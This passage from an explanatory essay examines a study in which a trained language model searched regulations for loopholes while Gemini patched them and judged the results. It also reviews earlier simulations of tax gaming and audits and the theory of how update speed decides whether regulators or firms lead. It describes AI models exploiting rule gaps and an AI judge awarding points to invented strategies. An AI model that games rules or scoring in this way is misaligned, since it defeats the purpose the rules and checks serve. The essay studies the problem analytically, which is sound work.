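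There is some evidence of how much the model relied on memory. When the researchers asked Qwen3 directly for loopholes in the historical settings, its answers covered about half of the strategies that training later produced. The fictional worlds are a better test because nobody had written about them before, and the trained model still found 52 percent of the loopholes planted in them. However, a language model had planted these loopholes using a list of well-known types, and each setting contained a concentrated one, whereas the gaps in a real rulebook are hidden among thousands of harmless provisions.

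An AI also did the scoring. To check it, the researchers had people with legal training review a sample of 100 pairs, each consisting of one strategy and one real repair. Two reviewers agreed on 83 of the pairs, and the AI judge agreed with them on 78 percent of those. On these 83 pairs, the judge declared 36 matches, of which the reviewers accepted 24, and it missed 6 that they had found. The rate of rediscovery may therefore be somewhat too high. Liu and colleagues argue that most of the disputed matches do not affect the rate, because the model had usually exploited the same gap at an earlier step.

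Gemini could also be fooled by made-up techniques. Evolutionary search produced an airline strategy involving "micro-entropy pulses" and "biometric mimicry", which no traveller uses, and strategies like this still scored competitively. The trained model's strategies were more realistic. However, in the paper's own check of 29 strategies that matched no historical repair, most were ordinary compliant behaviour that happened to earn points, so there is little evidence of new loopholes.

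Nobody carried out any of the strategies, and the simulations did not require the airline passenger to get a legal opinion or the executive to convince a board. In the tests where models wrote tax schemes, experts did grade the results against the law. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence that the mechanism exists, and say an expert would have to check any loophole before someone acted on it.

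The paper also measures progress in steps and attempts, which do not translate directly into days. Sixty strategies of at most 2,048 tokens each total at most about 123,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and a language model can write that much in well under a day. Training and scoring take additional time. These figures suggest that the search is quick, but they do not support a comparison with the 19 days between JPMorgan's strategies.

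Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, reads the study as a sign that institutions will face something like a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests overwhelms a website. The experiment doesn't test that, because one model attacked one set of rules at a time and the repairer never had a queue. The growing backlog of open loopholes described earlier depends on such a queue.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that regulators could run the search on a rule before adopting it. The search might miss about four in ten gaps, since it rediscovered 61 percent of known gaps in the historical test. The researchers grouped 781 of the trained model's strategies into 167 patterns, and 23 of these appeared in unrelated areas of regulation. Officials could check a draft for these recurring weaknesses, such as fragile thresholds, limits that apply per person and clauses that contradict each other,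 without training a model.

### Earlier simulations of taxpayers and officials

Researchers were testing rules against agents that exploit them before language models could read a statute. *The AI Economist* (2020) used reinforcement learning to train both simulated workers, who learned how to earn and spend in a small economy, and a planner, which learned to set income tax rates. The planner had access to public information such as each worker's income, but had to apply the same brackets to everyone.

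The workers also learned to game the tax. One way is to move income between tax years. If a schedule takes 40 percent of the first $50,000 and 10 percent of anything above that, someone who earns $50,000 in each of two years pays $40,000 in total. Earning nothing in the first year and $100,000 in the second would reduce the total to $25,000. A planner that studied only honest reporting would overestimate its revenue from such a schedule.

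Training both sides at once is unstable, because what one side has learned can stop working when the other changes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the developers dealt with this by first letting the workers adapt to random taxes, then having the planner learn alongside them.

In a simple economy where economists can calculate the best tax, the planner found nearly the same answer. In more complex economies, according to *The AI Economist* (2021), it balanced equality and productivity better than the standard tax formulas it was compared with, even though workers gamed its taxes. The planner looked for a tax schedule that still gave good results after workers had done their best to exploit it, whereas Gemini, in the loophole study, banned each trick as it appeared.

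The planner could do this because it knew what the workers were able to do. They could work, trade and shift income, but couldn't set up a company in Ireland unless someone had programmed that option. The survey identifies this as a limitation, because the ranking of tax policies depends on workers having no responses beyond the simulated ones. Loopholes are often responses that the simulation doesn't include.

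Another project let tax schemes and audits evolve against each other. *Tax non-compliance detection using co-evolution of tax evasion risk and audit likelihood* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2015) began the work, and *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) extended it. The team coded part of American partnership tax law into a program. A scheme is a series of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships, and each transaction looks compliant alone. An audit score sheet gives points to suspicious patterns, and the total determines how likely an audit is.

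If a scheme creates a deductible loss d and the score sheet gives it an audit score s between 0 and 1, the scheme is worth d × (1 − s) to the taxpayer, and the auditor's payoff is the negative of that amount. A $10 million loss with an audit score of 0.2 is worth $8 million to the taxpayer. If a change to the score sheet raises the audit score to 0.9, the scheme is worth only $1 million. The program keeps the most successful schemes and score sheets, combines and alters them, and repeats.

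Hemberg and colleagues tested the program on iBOB, a known scheme that uses several layers of partnerships to inflate the recorded cost of an asset, so that selling it produces less taxable gain. The program reproduced the scheme. After that, audits repeatedly came to detect the current schemes, and new schemes then escaped them. The researchers compare this cycle to the history of BOSS, a real tax shelter. After the authorities changed their audits to detect it, a variant called "Son of BOSS" appeared that the new audits missed.

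The oscillation differs from the steady accumulation in the loophole study, perhaps because the repairs worked differently. Gemini only added rules, whereas an auditor with limited attention has to stop looking for one pattern to look for another, which makes the old scheme safe again. Tax authorities that choose audits by risk score could have this problem even if they updated the score every day. Neither project gave one side a speed advantage, so they can't show how much the gap between fast firms and slow regulators matters.

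### How relative speed decides who leads

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when decision-makers and the people they judge adapt at different speeds. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people try to satisfy without deserving to, as when loan applicants open extra credit cards to raise their credit score. Earlier work assumed that the decision-maker moves first and everyone else responds at once. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time and showed that their relative speed determines which side in effect moves first.

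The side that updates less often becomes the leader. The faster side has time to settle on its best response between the slower side's moves, so the slower side's optimal move is the one that works best after that response. Zrnic and colleagues call a decision-maker proactive if it updates more slowly than the people it judges, and reactive if it updates faster.

The decision-maker chooses a rule θ, the others choose a behaviour μ, and the decision-maker's loss is L(μ, θ). If μ*(θ) is the others' best response to θ, a slow decision-maker should choose the θ that minimises L(μ*(θ), θ). A common mistake is to minimise L(μ, θ) for the behaviour seen today, which will change as soon as the rule does.

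Suppose a regulator is choosing between two rules. The first sets a threshold for each product. It is worth 100 to the public while firms behave as before, but only 10 once they split their products to stay under the threshold. The second limits a firm's total across all its products. It is cruder and worth 70, but it keeps that value because splitting products doesn't get around it. If firms adapt instantly and the regulator takes years to respond, the threshold rule is effectively worth 10, so the regulator should choose the limit on the total, even though the threshold looks better under current behaviour.

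The choice changes if the regulator can repair the threshold rule quickly. Let A be the avoidance lag and R the response lag, and assume that each repair restores the full value until firms find the next workaround. The average value of the threshold rule is then

10 + 90 × A ÷ (A + R)

which exceeds 70 only when A is more than twice R.

| Avoidance lag | Response lag | Average value of the threshold rule | Value of the limit on the total |
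|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 70 | 70 |
| 1 year | 5 years | 25 | 70 |
| 1 week | 1 year | 12 | 70 |
| 1 week | 1 day | 89 | 70 |

If a workaround appears ten years after a rule, a regulator that needs five years to respond can choose either rule. If AI agents shorten the ten years to a week, the regulator has to respond within three and a half days or abandon the threshold. If a firm needed 19 days, as JPMorgan did, the regulator would have about nine and a half days for each repair.

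In this formula, the quality of a repair matters as much as its speed, because a poor repair shortens the next avoidance lag. A repair that takes a month to write and holds for a year gives an average value of 93. A repair that takes a day to write gives 89 if it holds for a week, but only 55 if it holds for a day. Gemini's instant repairs often blocked only the wording of an exploit, which puts them at the weak end of this range.

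Once a regulator becomes faster than firms, firms can plan around its reactions. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of ride-hailing drivers who switched off their apps together. The pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers came back online to earn the higher fares. Similarly, a firm could provoke an automatic repair that hurts a competitor more than itself.

Responding second can still be the better position. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in the model of tax schemes and audits, responding second never hurts. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that for one common method of classification, both sides do better if the people being judged move first and the decision-maker responds. That result doesn't transfer directly to financial rules, because it concerns people who can change how they look to the classifier but not what they really are.

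The theory assumes that the decision-maker can choose its own speed, can measure how quickly others adapt, and is either much faster or much slower than they are. Zrnic and colleagues had large online platforms in mind. The operator of an agent economy could meet these conditions, because it sees every transaction and can change the software at any time. A financial regulator often learns how fast firms adapt only after they have done so, and the law limits how quickly it can respond.
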